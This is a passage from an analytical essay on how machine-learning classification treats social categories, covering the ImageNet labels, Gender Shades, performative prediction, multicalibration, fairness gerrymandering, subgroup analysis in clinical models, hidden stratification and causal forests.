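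Their definition combines a fact about a system with an effect on people. The studies of gender recognition establish that such systems use narrow criteria, but not that anyone who sees the output becomes more essentialist. The review collects harms that researchers have described, so it doesn't show how common each one is.

Kate Crawford makes a more sweeping argument in *Atlas of AI* (2021), which Brown examines in detail in *Ethics and AI Classification* (2025). Crawford's main example is ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures that researchers have used since 2009 to train and test image-recognition models. Its builders took their labels from WordNet, an existing database of words, and paid online workers who could sort about 50 images a minute. The categories for people included racist and sexist insults. They also included "debtor", "boss", and separate entries for "assistant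 professor" and "associate professor", although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank.

In 2019, after an art project let people see how ImageNet's labels applied to their own photographs, ImageNet's builders removed about 56% of its categories for people. Twelve graduate students had flagged those they considered offensive or sensitive. Crawford replied that deleting the worst labels doesn't change who has the power to classify, or the belief that a photograph can show what kind of person someone is.

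Brown finds five arguments in Crawford's chapter. Three of them allow for a remedy, which could be revising the labels, reforming the society whose prejudices the labels reflect, or no longer sorting people as if they were objects. The other two allow for none, because one holds that every act of classification exercises power and the other that turning things into data always strips away their context and reduces their qualities to quantities. Brown concludes that Crawford defends the argument from power most strongly but never makes clear whether the problem can be solved.

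The argument that all classification exercises power is too general to guide anyone, because it also applies to a library catalogue and gives no reason to remove "debtor" from ImageNet before "basketball player". The example of the professors supports a narrower and better objection, that some labels depend on information a picture does not contain. Brown reads Crawford as worrying more about AI than about older systems because AI's categories appear objective and hide who chose them. This is a claim about how people react to AI output, which experiments could test.

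### How acting on a category sustains it

In *Making Up People* (1986) and later work, the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people often change in response to being classified. A quark is unaffected by what physicists call it, but people may learn how experts classify them and then adopt the description, resist it or change their behaviour. The description then no longer fits, and the experts have to revise it. Hacking called this a looping effect. For example, nineteenth-century doctors began to describe "the homosexual" as a distinct kind of person, and people who fell under the description later took it over and gave it a different meaning.

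Looping can also strengthen a category. *Racial categories in machine learning* describes how the US census counted "mulattoes" in 1870 and added "quadroons" in 1890. By 1930 the census had dropped the mixed categories, following the rule that any African ancestry made a person Black. Government agencies, markets and social custom enforced the rule, and many people of mixed descent came to see themselves as Black.

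A category can also reinforce itself even when the people in it never learn how an institution has classified them. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when acting on it influences the outcome it was supposed to predict. Their example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

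One of their formulas shows how this can widen a gap between groups. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of customers, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other miss a payment each year. The bank predicts these rates and sets its charges accordingly. For every point a group's predicted rate is above 50%, higher charges add 0.3 points to its actual rate, and for every point below 50%, lower charges subtract 0.3 points. A prediction of 60% therefore raises the first group's rate to 60 + 0.3 × 10, or 63%. The bank then retrains its model on the new figures and repeats the process.

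| Round | Predicted rates | Rates after the bank acts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any prediction | none | 60% and 40% | 20 |
| 1 | 60% and 40% | 63% and 37% | 26 |
| 2 | 63% and 37% | 63.9% and 36.1% | 27.8 |
| 3 | 63.9% and 36.1% | 64.2% and 35.8% | 28.3 |
| Eventually | 64.3% and 35.7% | 64.3% and 35.7% | 28.6 |

The loop settles because each round adds only three tenths of what the previous round added. Perdomo and colleagues call the end point performatively stable because retraining no longer changes the model. Its predictions now match the outcomes exactly, so a calibration check would show no error, even though the bank's charges produce 8.6 of the 28.6 points. Group membership now accounts for about 8% of the variance in missed payments, up from 4%. This makes the category more useful for prediction and gives the bank a reason to keep using it.

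A bank that accounted for its own influence could make matters worse. In this example, the model with the lowest average squared error under Perdomo and colleagues' formula predicts 75% for one group and 25% for the other. The actual rates would then be 67.5% and 32.5%, a gap of 35 points. The predictions are too extreme, but they move the groups' actual rates far enough apart to make individual outcomes easier to predict.

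The numbers are invented, and real borrowers may respond much less or much more. Whether the predictions widen or narrow the gap also depends on what the institution does. If the bank offered help to the group with the higher predicted rate, each predicted point above 50% might lower the actual rate by 0.3 points, and each point below 50% might raise it by 0.3 points. The gap would then settle at about 15 points instead of 29.

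*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, describes how predictions in hospitals can prevent or bring about the predicted outcome. If a model predicts that a patient will probably be readmitted soon after discharge, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents it. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw treatment, and the patient dies. The review also describes a loop that hides evidence of error. A lender learns about repayment only from the loans it approves, so if it wrongly rejects a whole group, its later data will contain nobody from that group whose repayment could reveal the mistake.

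In the bank example, retraining changed the predicted rates but never the two groups. Lu, Kay and McKee make this contrast central to their criticism of machine learning in *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities* (2022). They say developers treat identity as discrete, essential to the person, and unchanging over time and context. In their example, a man records himself as heterosexual in a workplace survey because he prefers not to disclose his sexuality there, but looks only for men on a dating app. A system that combined the two sources would search for one true value, even though he had reasons for each answer.

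Lu and colleagues argue that people change social categories by disputing, adapting or parodying them. The people a model classifies cannot change its labels in this way, so as models become part of everyday life, they may keep existing categories from changing. Lu and colleagues grant that a model must simplify to be useful. But they would still find a continuous score inadequate, because no scale of "how Black" a person is holds in every context.

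Their criticism describes a deployed model well, but it overstates how fixed the labels are. ImageNet's builders removed more than half their categories for people, and Google changed its labels with a notice to developers. A label in software is easier to change than a habit of thought. Labels usually persist because people want to reuse old data, compare this year's figures with last year's, or keep a product working with other software. These are institutional decisions, and institutions made similar ones when they kept records on paper.

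### Older lists, and people who want to be on them

Hanna and colleagues trace official classification back to early agricultural states, which counted the people under their control and had to decide who was a slave. Fixed categories therefore predate computers, though even official lists can change, as the US census has. Most modern censuses let people choose their own answers, whereas gender recognition software assigns a gender to people who may not know a camera is there. Another difference is that a supplier's list of gender categories can end up in many products whose developers never thought about it.

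Many people outside the standard categories also want to be counted. When Scheuerman and colleagues collected their data, Instagram had about 2.8 million posts tagged #nonbinary and 1.9 million tagged #agender. The numbers show that many people want categories of their own, although people can use a label proudly and still not want a stranger's software to apply it. Since 2000 the US census has let people mark more than one race, a change multiracial Americans had campaigned for. Keyes, who is trans, complains that research relying on gender recognition cannot study trans communities, an omission that a better list of categories would help to correct.

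Keyes recommends that researchers use what people disclose about themselves, or ask them. This avoids assigning people to the wrong category and lets them supply categories that are missing. Analysts still have to group the answers, because they can't calculate reliable averages from hundreds of different descriptions, many used by only one or two people. An institution can also collect detailed answers and then discard the detail. Scheuerman and colleagues cite research by Rena Bivens and Oliver Haimson on Facebook, which gave users more ways to describe their gender but kept fitting non-binary users into two categories for advertisers.

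## Overall scores that hide subgroups, and measurements that reveal them

A system's overall accuracy is an average over everyone in the test, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 2% of the 950 people in a large group and 40% of the 50 people in a small one. It makes 19 + 20 = 39 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and its developer can truthfully report an accuracy of 96.1%. If it were wrong about every member of the small group, its accuracy would still be 93.1%.

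Accuracy can also mislead within a single group when few of its members have the condition a model is meant to detect. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a clinical model's results for subgroups that software identified in medical data. For men with a high body mass index, the model was right 89% of the time but detected only about 10% of the cases.

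### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a well-known audit, broke down results by subgroup to expose this kind of failure in software that guesses gender from a face. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ as they stood in April and May 2017. The test sets then available were poorly suited to the task. In two common ones, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% and 7.4% were darker-skinned women.

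Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with mostly dark-skinned or mostly light-skinned populations. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which Buolamwini and Gebru merged into "lighter" and "darker". The table gives the share of each subgroup that the software misclassified.

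| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results by one attribute at a time would have revealed only part of the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, about half its rate for darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but accounted for 61% to 72% of each product's errors.

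The portraits from the African parliaments were generally of lower quality, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and members' skin tones varied most. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else, although the group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. They caution that skin tone may not be the whole cause. The training data may also have contained too few examples of these women's facial features or ways of presenting themselves.

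The audit used the products' two gender labels. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled each member as a man or a woman from their name, title and photograph, and acknowledged that this was a reductionist view of gender. Because an audit can reveal differences only between groups that it distinguishes, this one could not detect the missing-category errors that Scheuerman and colleagues later measured. Buolamwini and Gebru also noted that the skin-type scale is skewed towards lighter skin, with three of its six types applying to people whom others see as white.

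These error rates are no longer current, but later audits found similar gaps in other technologies. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a medical review, cites a test of five commercial speech-recognition systems that got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers of the same age and gender. It also cites research showing that chest X-ray classifiers missed disease more often in women, Black patients, poorer patients and people in more than one of these groups. *One Size Fits None* (2025) found that a model for predicting the failure of transplanted organs performed worse for women and older patients, and also for a subgroup that isn't a social category, recipients of organs from deceased donors.

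### Twenty-six groups inside four

A broad category can also hide subgroups. US health records often list patients only as "Asian", although diabetes is nearly twice as common among Indian patients as among Chinese patients. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) asked whether such labels also hide differences in how well medical risk scores work.

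The study used records of 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 patients to a Boston hospital, where patients could choose a broad group or a more specific one, such as "Asian - Chinese". Their choices were sorted into four broad groups (white, Black, Asian and Hispanic/Latino) and 26 smaller groups within them. Four of the 26 contained the patients who had chosen only a broad label, including 92% of white patients and 83% of Black patients.

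The study covered three outcomes: admission to hospital (about 45% of visits), death in hospital or a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (about 6%), and a return to the emergency department within 72 hours (about 3%). Two of the five risk scores were existing formulas that add up points for age and vital signs. Movva and colleagues trained models for the other three, one for each outcome, on 64 facts about each patient.

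They measured performance in four ways:

- The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the score wrongly flags.
- The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom it misses.
- The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve is the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it.
- The area under the precision-recall curve summarises, over all possible cut-offs, how many real cases the score finds and how many of its alarms are correct.

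The trained models did worse on the last of these measures for Brazilian patients than for white patients as a whole, across all three outcomes. Among Hispanic patients, the models predicted hospital admission worse than average for Colombians and Mexicans and better than average for Salvadorans.

Movva and colleagues then calculated the standard deviation of the models' performance across the four coarse groups. They compared it with the standard deviation across the granular groups inside each coarse group, averaged over the four. They did this for three outcomes and four measures, and in nine of the 12 comparisons performance varied more inside the coarse groups than between them, sometimes more than twice as much.

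Chance could produce this pattern because estimates from small groups vary more. To check, Movva and colleagues shrank the coarse groups to the average size of the granular ones and got the same result in the same nine comparisons. But the confidence intervals were wider, and all the data came from one hospital. The study is strong evidence that coarse labels hide differences, but weaker evidence that the hidden differences are usually larger than the visible ones.

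Performance had no significant relationship to a group's size for hospital admission or for death or intensive care, so a shortage of data on small groups was not the main cause. The granular groups differed in how often the outcomes occurred, in the illnesses people arrived with, and in what the same facts predicted, which is the interaction that the single line missed in the tutoring example. For instance, nurses rate each patient's urgency from 1 to 5, and in three of the four coarse groups, the link between that rating and death or intensive care varied between granular groups. Adding a fixed number of points for each group would not fix this, because it would leave the ranking of patients within the group unchanged.

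Two later studies looked for similar differences in PREVENT, a set of equations that the American Heart Association introduced in 2023 to predict cardiovascular disease without using race. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, followed 542,848 adults in Southern California for up to ten years. They calculated the ratio of average predicted risk to the observed rate, which is ideally 1. The basic equation overestimated risk by 18% for Asian adults as a whole, a ratio of 1.18, but the ratio ranged from 1.04 for Southeast Asians other than Vietnamese to 1.39 for Koreans. That range is about as wide as the gap between all Asian adults and white adults, whose ratio was 0.84.

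The result depends on the equation, however. A fuller version adds blood sugar, a kidney test and neighbourhood deprivation where those data exist. With it, the Asian groups' figures ranged only from 0.83 to 1.07, while the gap between Asian and white adults barely changed. Au and colleagues also criticise the practice of combining Asian people with Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. The basic equation overestimated risk for Asian people and underestimated it for Pacific Islanders, so the errors would partly cancel in a combined figure.

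Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, studied 361,778 patients in Northern California. They used a calibration slope, for which 1 is again ideal but values below 1 indicate overestimated risk. The slope was 0.84 for Asian patients overall, 0.99 for Asian Indians and 0.73 for Chinese patients. Both teams judged that the equations worked well overall but found that the basic equation overestimated risk for Chinese patients. For Filipino patients, Au and colleagues found only a slight overestimate, while Yan and colleagues found a large one. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a result for one subgroup will hold in another health system.

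### Equal by race, equal by gender

Checking each attribute separately can miss even the complete exclusion of a subgroup. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a system that accepts someone only if they are a Black man or a white woman. Suppose 100 people from each of four subgroups apply:

| Accepted | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
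| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

A system can accept 50% of applicants of each race and 50% of each gender while accepting no Black women or white men. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to make an unfair result look fair. It can happen unintentionally, and they found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports later research showing that common methods for making systems fairer often pass the test for each attribute but still fail substantially for subgroups defined by several attributes at once.

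Kearns and colleagues propose testing a long list of subgroups, including ones that combine attributes such as race and gender. For each subgroup, the auditor multiplies its share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and the product must stay below a chosen limit. Black women in the example score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. But a group that makes up 1% of applicants scores only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 even if the system rejects all of them, so it passes with a limit of 0.01. Kearns and colleagues allow this deliberately, because nobody can estimate a very small group's rate reliably. Their test protects many subgroups that checking race and gender separately would miss, but it doesn't protect the smallest ones.

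As with calibration, no imperfect system could pass for every possible group, and even a sensible list of groups can be too long to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to a prediction problem. If a model can use people's race, gender and other protected attributes to predict the system's decisions better than a constant guess would, some subgroup is getting different treatment. No fast method is likely to solve this problem for every dataset, but ordinary learning algorithms often solve it in practice. Kearns and colleagues used them on data about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes. The resulting classifiers had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups and were still accurate enough to be useful.

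### Finding and correcting miscalibrated subgroups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, apply a similar idea to risk scores. A score can be calibrated for a population and still be wrong for groups within it, as it was for the borrowers with and without savings. Their stronger requirement is multicalibration. Let C be a list of groups, which may overlap. For a group S on the list and a score v, let S_v be the members of S who receive that score. The model is multicalibrated if, for every S and every v,

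|average outcome in S_v − v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance, such as 0.02. In words, the scores must be calibrated within every group on the list, not just overall. The formal definition uses underlying probabilities in place of outcomes, which makes little difference in large groups, and it excuses scores that very few members of a group receive.

The algorithm searches for a group and a score that break the rule, corrects the predictions for those people, and searches again. Suppose the lender now records savings and divides its borrowers into four subgroups of equal size. The list C contains only four broad groups: people with savings, people without, people under 30, and people aged 30 or over.

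| Borrowers | Actual default rate | Starting score | After checking by savings | After checking by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, savings | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Under 30, no savings | 40% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 30 or over, savings | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 or over, no savings | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% |

The algorithm starts by giving everyone a score of 20%, the overall default rate. People with savings default at a rate of 10%, so it subtracts 10 points from their scores. People without savings default at a rate of 30%, so it adds 10 points to theirs. It then checks the age groups, one score at a time. Among people under 30 with a score of 30%, the default rate is 40%, so it adds another 10 points. Among older people with that score, the rate is 20%, so it subtracts 10. It runs another round, finds nothing to correct, and stops.

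The algorithm separated young people without savings even though nobody had put that group on the list. It did so because it checked each score within each group, and by then the score carried information about savings.

Every correction brings the predictions closer to the true rates. If a set of people makes up a share β of the population and their scores are off by δ points, correcting them reduces the average squared error by β × δ². In the example, this error falls from 150 to 50 and then to 0. The algorithm ignores errors within the tolerance and sets of people below a minimum size, so each correction reduces the error by at least a fixed amount. Since the error can't fall below zero, the process must end after a limited number of corrections.

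The same reasoning shows why multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the procedure can turn any existing model into one that is about as accurate, and that when it changes the predictions a lot, they become more accurate. Treating people less like an average is therefore largely the same task here as predicting their outcomes well. Rules that force error rates to be equal across groups do not come with this guarantee about accuracy.

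Multicalibration can't correct for attributes the lender never recorded. It also calibrates scores to the recorded outcomes, so if past discrimination lowered a group's income and raised its default rate, the scores will accurately reproduce that difference. The original method also requires someone to list the groups to protect. *MCGrad* (2025), which describes a version used in commercial systems, reports that industry had made almost no use of multicalibration before, and that many engineers struggled to say which groups needed protection. Its method does not require them to define the groups by hand, and it improved the models' predictions as well as their calibration.

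### Ten people in each cell

A longer list of attributes protects more subgroups, but soon leaves little data on each one. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide a population into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subgroups, so a dataset of 10,000 people has an average of about ten in each.

Suppose every cell contains exactly ten people and has a true default rate of 20%. By chance alone, about 110 cells would have no defaults, and about 124 would have a rate of 40% or more. An analyst who took these raw rates as the true rates would see large differences between subgroups where none exist. Splitting the same 10,000 people into two halves by a single attribute would typically give each half a rate within about half a percentage point of 20%, but it would hide any differences among the 512 cells in each half.

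The problem is common in medical data. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) tested models that read ultrasound scans of the heart. The confidence interval for accuracy was 21 percentage points wide for white patients and between 67 and 100 points wide for the other racial and ethnic groups. An interval 100 points wide rules out no possible accuracy. In Yan and colleagues' study, the estimated range for the calibration slope was 0.92 to 1.10 for 19,528 Mexican patients and 0.54 to 1.36 for 861 Puerto Rican patients.

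Evaluating a model only on broad groups can hide its errors on narrower ones. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) searched for patients whose risk several clinical models misjudged, and most of the subgroups it found combined three or more characteristics.

Analysts often drop the smallest groups or merge them into "other", as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out. Yan and colleagues merged every group with fewer than 200 people, which put half of their Hispanic patients in "other Hispanic". Merging makes the estimate more stable, but the members of the merged group may have little in common. *meval* (2025), a software package for evaluating medical models, lets users set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. It also gives a confidence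 interval for every result, which shows the uncertainty but doesn't reduce it.

Partial pooling is a compromise between the noisy figure for a small cell and the stable average for everyone. It takes a weighted average of the two:

estimate = w × cell's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of people in the cell, and k is the variance of individual outcomes within a cell divided by the variance of the true rates between cells. The more the true rates differ between cells, the smaller k is and the more weight each cell's own data get. Suppose the overall default rate is 20% and k is 30, which means the true rates have a standard deviation of about 7 points between cells. If five of the ten people in a cell default, w is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 20 = 27.5%. If 150 of 300 people default, the estimate is about 47%.

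Related methods have performed well in tests. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) simulated six crossed subgroups, one of which held only 5% of the data. Bayesian estimates, which combine the data with a prior expectation, were more accurate than the raw figures at every sample size. *A structured regression approach* uses patterns across related subgroups to obtain reliable estimates, even for some subgroups with fewer than 25 people.

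Partial pooling reduces the typical error over all cells by moving small groups towards the average. This is a mild form of flattening that affects small, unusual groups most. If the true rate in the first cell is 50%, the estimate of 27.5% is much worse than the raw figure. Pooling by race and gender separately would not help in the gerrymandering example, because the acceptance rate is 50% for each race and each gender. If an auditor had records of only ten Black women, all rejected, the pooled estimate with k at 30 would be 37.5%, which looks like a modest disadvantage.

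If the system accepted half of all Black women, it would reject ten in a row only once in 1,024 times. But an auditor who checks 1,024 such groups should expect about one such result by chance, and would need more records from that group to tell whether the system excludes its members.

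## Algorithms that find variation nobody had labelled

An audit by race or gender can compare only groups that someone has already listed. Machine learning can also search for unnamed differences. The best evidence that it restores nuance comes from medicine, where it has found differences among patients with the same label.

### Knee pain that the X-ray grade missed

Osteoarthritis is a disease that breaks down joints. Radiologists use X-rays to grade its severity in the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Two people with the same grade can have very different amounts of pain, and Black patients in the United States report more pain on average than other patients with the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. Another is that the scale, which doctors developed decades ago with white British patients, misses physical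 damage.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a 2021 study that set out to separate these explanations. The researchers trained a neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable weights, to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays. The pain score runs from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (none). They used 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients for training and tuning, counting each knee separately at each visit. They set aside 11,320 observations from 1,295 other patients and did not analyse them until they had settled the training procedure.

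In that second set, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers then calculated how much of the gap remained between patients with equally severe knee damage, measured first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction.

| Measure of severity | Remaining racial gap, in points | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
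| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the two shares, 3–16% and 33–56%, do not overlap. The network also accounted for 32% of the pain gap between lower-income and other patients, compared with 16% for the grade.

These results depended on the choice of target. As a check, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grade, and it reproduced 87% of the variation in grades. That would be a success by most tests, but a network that accurately reproduces the grade also misses what the grade leaves out. The patients' own reports contained that missing information. The main network's primary target was pain, though it also learned to predict the grade and 18 other X-ray features, which helped it pick up medically relevant patterns.

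The network did more than make the old scale finer. When the researchers sorted its predictions into five bins the same sizes as the five grades, the bins matched the radiologists' grades only 49% of the time, but still accounted for about four and a half times as much of the racial gap as the grades did.

The mix of patients in the training data mattered too. A network trained without any Black patients reduced the gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Five networks trained on equally large samples that included Black patients reduced it 4.9 times as much, on average.

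Surgeons are more likely to replace knees with high grades. In a simulation where surgery required both severe pain and severe disease, replacing the grade with the network's measure raised the share of Black patients' knees eligible for surgery from 11% to 22%. The total number of knees counted as severely diseased was the same under both measures, so the increase came entirely from ranking the knees differently.

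### What the network may have detected

Grote and Keeling point out that the study locates the source of the pain in the knee without giving a causal explanation. Nobody knows which features of the X-rays the network uses. Even if it detects real damage, the damage may have a social cause, such as years of heavy work, so the result does not support the idea that Black and white patients' knees differ by nature.

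The network may also have learned to recognise race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that models can do this with medical images. If the network predicted two extra points of pain for every Black patient only because it recognised their race from the X-ray, adjusting for its predictions would shrink the racial gap in pain by up to two points without revealing anything about the knee.

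The predictions still tracked pain among patients of the same race, income and education, so the network had learned more than race, though race could still have contributed to the 43%. The network trained without Black patients provides better evidence. It could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it accounted for roughly 20% of the gap, more than twice as much as the grade. Including Black patients may have improved the predictions further because the network learned signs of disease that are more common among them, or partly because it recognised race.

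More than half the gap remained. According to UNC School of Medicine's summary of an outside commentary on the study, reducing the disparity will also require attention to social and psychological causes, including stress from systemic racism.

The gain for individual patients was modest. The network's predictions accounted for 16% of the variance in pain and the grade for 10%, so most of the differences between patients remained unexplained.

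A separate team, Hill, Byrum and colleagues, trained similar networks on the same collection of X-rays and accounted for 14% of the variance (*An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, 2023). Their model identified 56% of the 710 knees that radiologists had graded 0 but in which patients reported substantial pain. It identified only 15% of the 88 knees with the opposite mismatch, the highest grade but little pain. Another of their models was 96% accurate at predicting whether a score was below 50, but only because such scores were rare. It found just 4 of the 472 knees with scores that low.

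Hill and colleagues did not test whether their networks reduced the racial gap. Their work supports the finding that X-rays contain information about pain that the grade misses, but they used the same patients, so it doesn't show that the finding holds elsewhere. *Assessing Pain Research*, a review of methods for studying pain, also cautions against generalising from the 2021 result. It calls the result uncommon in machine learning, which more often risks preserving or widening existing disparities.

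### Subgroups hidden inside a diagnosis

A diagnosis can cover several kinds of case, and a model may do well on the common kind while failing on another that nobody labelled separately. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this hidden stratification. Their main example is a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays.

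A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The model's area under the curve, the chance that it ranks a random case above a random non-case, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model had apparently learned to spot the treatment as well as the disease. About 80% of the cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The model was more likely to miss untreated patients, for whom the condition can be fatal.

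Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subgroups. In the first, experts list the important kinds of case in advance and label them. When a radiologist did this for hip fractures, a model that detected 98% of fractures overall turned out to detect only 90% of subtle ones. This method misses any important subgroup that the experts leave off the list. In the second, a reviewer looks for patterns in the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may overlook a rare subgroup.

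The third way is to let an algorithm sort the cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied a clustering method, which groups similar cases without using labels, to the features that the pneumothorax model had computed for each X-ray. In the high-error cluster, 17% of the cases had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A reviewer shown the two clusters would have had a strong clue that the model did worse on cases without drains.

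The same method failed on X-rays of arms and hands. The model did badly on degenerative joint disease, with an area under the curve of 0.76 against 0.91 overall, but the clustering barely separated these cases, which made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests a general reason for such failures. Training encourages a network to discard variation that seems irrelevant to its label, so the features passed to the clustering algorithm may lack the difference that causes the errors.

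Hidden subgroups often have little to do with social categories. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging can follow technical or anatomical differences as well as demographic ones, and that developers' records do not always describe the relevant difference. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of breast X-rays, models were more likely to miss abnormalities that appeared as distortions in the tissue pattern. Race had no significant association with missed cases, so a report broken down only by race would not have shown this weakness.

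Hidden stratification partly supports both sides of the debate. The pneumothorax model treated different patients alike because its builders had given them the same label, as critics of fixed categories would expect. Examining the model's errors then revealed that the patients differed, though a radiologist was needed to recognise how.

### Who benefits from a treatment

The knee study's simulation identified more Black patients for surgery, but it could not show that surgery would help them. That depends on the treatment effect, the difference between a person's outcome with the treatment and without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers estimate an average among people with the same recorded attributes:

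τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here Y(1) is the outcome with treatment, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and X is the person's recorded attributes. Like a risk score, this is a conditional average, so it does not show what the treatment will do for a particular person.

Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed a method called a causal forest to estimate these effects. A forest consists of many decision trees, each of which divides people into groups by asking questions such as whether they are over 60. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), which applies the method to countries' adoption of the euro, describes four steps:

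1. Give each tree a random sample of the data.
2. At each split, choose the attribute and cut-off that make the treatment effects on the two sides differ most.
3. Use one part of the sample to choose the splits and another part to estimate the effect in each resulting group.
4. Average the estimates from all the trees.

Suppose a school randomly assigns pupils to an extra weekly hour of tutoring. As in the earlier example, it adds one mark for the 90% who sleep enough and takes one away from the rest, for an average gain of 0.8. If a tree splits the pupils by gender, it finds an effect of 0.8 in both groups, whereas if it splits them by sleep, it finds +1 and −1. It therefore chooses sleep, even though nobody specified in advance that sleep mattered. This works only if the school recorded sleep or something closely related to it.

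Step 3, which statisticians call honest estimation, protects against the common mistake of treating a chance difference as a real one. Suppose instead that tutoring has the same effect on everyone. The school has 1,000 pupils, half of them tutored, and their marks have a standard deviation of 10. An analyst tries 20 unrelated attributes, each of which splits the pupils into equal halves, and compares the effect of tutoring in the two halves. Each comparison has a standard error of about 1.3 marks, so the largest of the 20 differences will typically be about 2.7 marks by chance alone. If the analyst reports that figure, readers will think tutoring helps one group far more than another. In new samples of pupils, the difference for the same attribute would average zero.

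Wager and Athey proved that their estimates approach the true effects as the amount of data grows, and showed how to calculate confidence intervals for them. The proof assumes that among people with the same recorded attributes, nothing else affects both the outcome and who gets the treatment. A randomised trial ensures this, but hospital records may not. If surgeons prefer to operate on patients with family at home to help them recover, and nobody records this, a causal forest's estimate of the benefit of surgery will include some of the benefit of the family's help. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (2019) describes a version that first predicts each person's outcome and chance of treatment from the recorded attributes. This step can adjust for recorded differences between treated and untreated people, but not for unrecorded ones.

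### Clusters in evenly spread data

Clustering algorithms are easier to misread, because they return groups whether or not the data contain any. In k-means, a common method, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the data, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

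Suppose thousands of patients have pain scores spread evenly from 0 to 9. K-means with three clusters splits the scale at 3 and 6, producing groups with averages of 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5. An analyst could call them mild, moderate and severe. The three averages account for 89% of the variance in the scores, and the algorithm would make almost the same cuts in any large random sample of the patients. But it groups a patient who scores 5.9 with one who scores 3.1 rather than with one who scores 6.1, whose score is much closer.

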